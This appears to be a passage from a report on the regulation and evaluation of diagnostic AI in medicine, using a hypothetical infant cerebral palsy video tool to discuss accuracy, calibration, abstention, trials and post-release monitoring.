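In Great Britain, diagnostic software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on EU directives from the 1990s. The regulations require devices to be safe and to perform as intended, but contain no specific rule on explaining an algorithm's output. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation, so the EU's reform matters there too. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* traces that reform to an evaluation, begun in 2024, of the existing rules.

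In 2024 the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, also published voluntary principles with its American and Canadian counterparts. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* describes transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Explanations are therefore one part of transparency under these principles, and some devices won't have them.

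### A hypothetical tool for infant videos

Imagine a company that sells a tool much like the infant system of Groos and colleagues. Parents film their three-month-old on a phone, the software tracks the body points, and a hospital receives a risk of cerebral palsy. In the EU, the tool would be at least a class IIa device and therefore high-risk under the AI Act. If the company launched it in 2029 and medical devices were still under the full set of duties, these would be the main ones:

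| Duty | What would meet it | What a heatmap would add |
|---|---|---|
| State accuracy, including for relevant groups | Results by age and by type of cerebral palsy | Nothing |
| State what can lower accuracy | Tests with poor light, loose clothing and misplaced body points | Ideas for what to test |
| Make the output interpretable | The threshold, and the share of flagged infants who have the condition | A place to look in the video, if the map is faithful |
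| Guard against over-reliance | Training, and a first judgement before the output appears | Possibly the opposite effect |
| Let staff overrule the output | A clear procedure and a second examination | A reason for doubt in some cases |
| Keep records and monitor performance | Logs, software versions and later diagnoses | Little |

The third duty shows how much a clinician could learn without a heatmap. In Groos and colleagues' test set, 15% of the infants had cerebral palsy, as did 15 of the 22 infants the tool flagged (68%). In a clinic where only 5% of infants have the condition, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about only 39% of the infants it flagged. If that clinic were given only the 68% figure, it would overestimate how many of its flagged infants have cerebral palsy.

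If the company added a heatmap, the instructions would have to describe it, and EU device law prohibits misleading claims about what a device can do. If the instructions said that red body points showed abnormal movements, the company would need evidence for that. The tests on the infant ensemble wouldn't be enough, since its maps only narrowly beat random rankings at finding the points that mattered most.

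In the United States, the tool would be a medical device because it analyses video. The company would need FDA authorisation and would have to show that the tool was accurate enough for its purpose. In Great Britain, the case would also rest mainly on performance, and neither regulator would have to refuse the tool because it lacked a heatmap.

### Two authorised products

Canvas Dx, which the FDA authorised in 2021 to help diagnose autism in young children, is a useful comparison because it also uses videos filmed by parents. Unlike the usual movement classifier, it relies on trained analysts to watch the videos and answer questions about the child's behaviour. An algorithm then combines their answers with questionnaires completed by a parent and a doctor, and returns a positive result, a negative result or no result.

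*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children. The device gave a result for only 32% of them. It was right in 81% of its positive results and 98% of its negative ones. Sensitivity was also 98%, but that figure excludes the children who got no result. The published percentages imply that the device correctly flagged only about half of the autistic children in the study.

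The second product, Rune Labs' StrivePD, measures tremor and dyskinesia (involuntary movements that Parkinson's medication can cause) with an Apple Watch. The FDA cleared it in 2022. Powers, Etezadi-Amoli and colleagues (2021) had tested the underlying method with 343 patients in *Smartwatch inertial sensors continuously monitor real-world motor fluctuations in Parkinson's disease*. The measurements had a correlation of 0.80 with clinicians' tremor ratings. Changes after treatment matched clinicians' expectations in 94% of the patients assessed.

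The main published evidence for both products is their agreement with specialists, not explanations of individual results. Explanations matter less for StrivePD than for a diagnostic classifier, because StrivePD reports something a clinician can also see. If the watch records a strong tremor all morning, the doctor can ask the patient or look at the hand. A predicted risk of cerebral palsy is harder to check because the diagnosis may be a year or two away.

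### External validation and calibration

Testing a model in hospitals that supplied no training data can expose failures that a plausible map would hide. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that a sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in their hospital, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

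Such a test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If two hospitals both film high-risk infants on a ward and healthy ones at home, a classifier that uses the raw video could do well in both by recognising the ward. A map that highlighted the cot could reveal this. If the input is a tracked skeleton, the map can't highlight the cot, and any difference in camera angle would be harder to spot.

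Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 infants with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have cerebral palsy. In the infant clinic that Sporsem and colleagues studied, clinicians re-examined their own judgement because the model predicted a risk of 76%. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on the model's calibration for infants like theirs.

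Calibration can fail simply because a condition is rarer in the new clinic. If nothing else differs, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease in the new clinic / odds in the old one)

A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1. If the model was calibrated where 15% of infants had cerebral palsy and moves to a clinic where 5% do, the corrected odds are 1 × (0.053 / 0.176), or about 0.30, which is a risk of 23%. The clinic could not tell from the attribution map or the AUROC that the predicted risk was more than twice as high as it should be, because neither would change.

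Checking calibration requires many patients. Groos and colleagues' test set included only 21 infants with cerebral palsy, too few to divide into several risk levels and compare predicted risk with outcomes at each level.

### Models that abstain

A classifier can also be set to withhold its least certain predictions. With an error rate of 13 in 139, the infant system would misclassify about 94 of 1,000 infants. If 50 of those errors were among the 200 least certain predictions, withholding those 200 would lower the error rate from 9.4% to 5.5% among the remaining 800, but clinicians would have to assess 200 infants without the tool. Developers should therefore report accuracy together with the share of patients who receive a prediction, as the Canvas Dx study did.

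Conformal prediction is one way to set the limit. The developer takes patients the model wasn't trained on and gives each an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class. The scores are then ranked from lowest to highest. For a target of 90% and n patients, the cut-off is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. With 139 infants, that is the 126th score. For a new infant, the tool lists every class whose score is at or below the cut-off. If it lists both "cerebral palsy" and "no cerebral palsy", the result is inconclusive. If new infants come from the same population as the 139, the list will include the correct class at least 90% of the time on average.

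That guarantee can mislead when a condition is rare. A tool could include the right class for all 118 infants without cerebral palsy but only 8 of the 21 with it, which is still 126 of 139 overall, or 91%. Setting a separate cut-off for each class solves this, but the cut-off for cerebral palsy would then depend on just 21 infants.

Abstention explicitly signals to a clinician that the model has no reliable answer, which a map doesn't do. However, it can't catch confident errors. The infant system, for example, confidently cleared two infants who had cerebral palsy. The gait model misclassified a Parkinson's patient as having ALS, and that prediction would also have passed a probability limit of 0.7, although the attributions gave a reason to doubt it.

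### Trials and monitoring

A prospective trial follows new patients and can measure what happens when clinicians use the tool. Clinicians would assess some infants with the tool and others without it, and researchers would compare how early infants in each group were diagnosed and how many healthy infants had unnecessary examinations. Such a trial can show that an accurate tool changes nothing because clinicians ignore it, or does harm because they trust it too much.

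Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose clinicians alone recognise 70% of infants with cerebral palsy by five months of age, and the tool might raise this to 85%. A trial with the usual statistical power would need about 120 infants with the condition in each group. At a clinic where 5% have it, that means about 2,400 infants per group. Testing whether a heatmap raised the figure from 85% to 90% would take over 13,000 per group. Experiments with recorded cases are a more realistic way to test the heatmap, because researchers can include as many errors as they like.

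Monitoring a tool after release can catch changes that earlier tests could not, such as a new phone camera or an update to the tracking software. Cerebral palsy may be diagnosed too late to give early warning that the tool has become less accurate, but a hospital can track how many infants the tool flags. If it normally flags 9% and the hospital assesses 200 infants a month, about 18 flags are expected, with a standard deviation of about four, so 30 in one month would be a good reason to investigate.

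The alarm rate wouldn't show what had changed, but the attribution maps could help if the hospital had stored the recordings. For example, if the average relevance had moved from the legs to the left wrist since the last software update, an engineer could start by checking how the software tracks that wrist. Drawing the tracked skeleton over a few of the videos would show whether the software now misplaces it.
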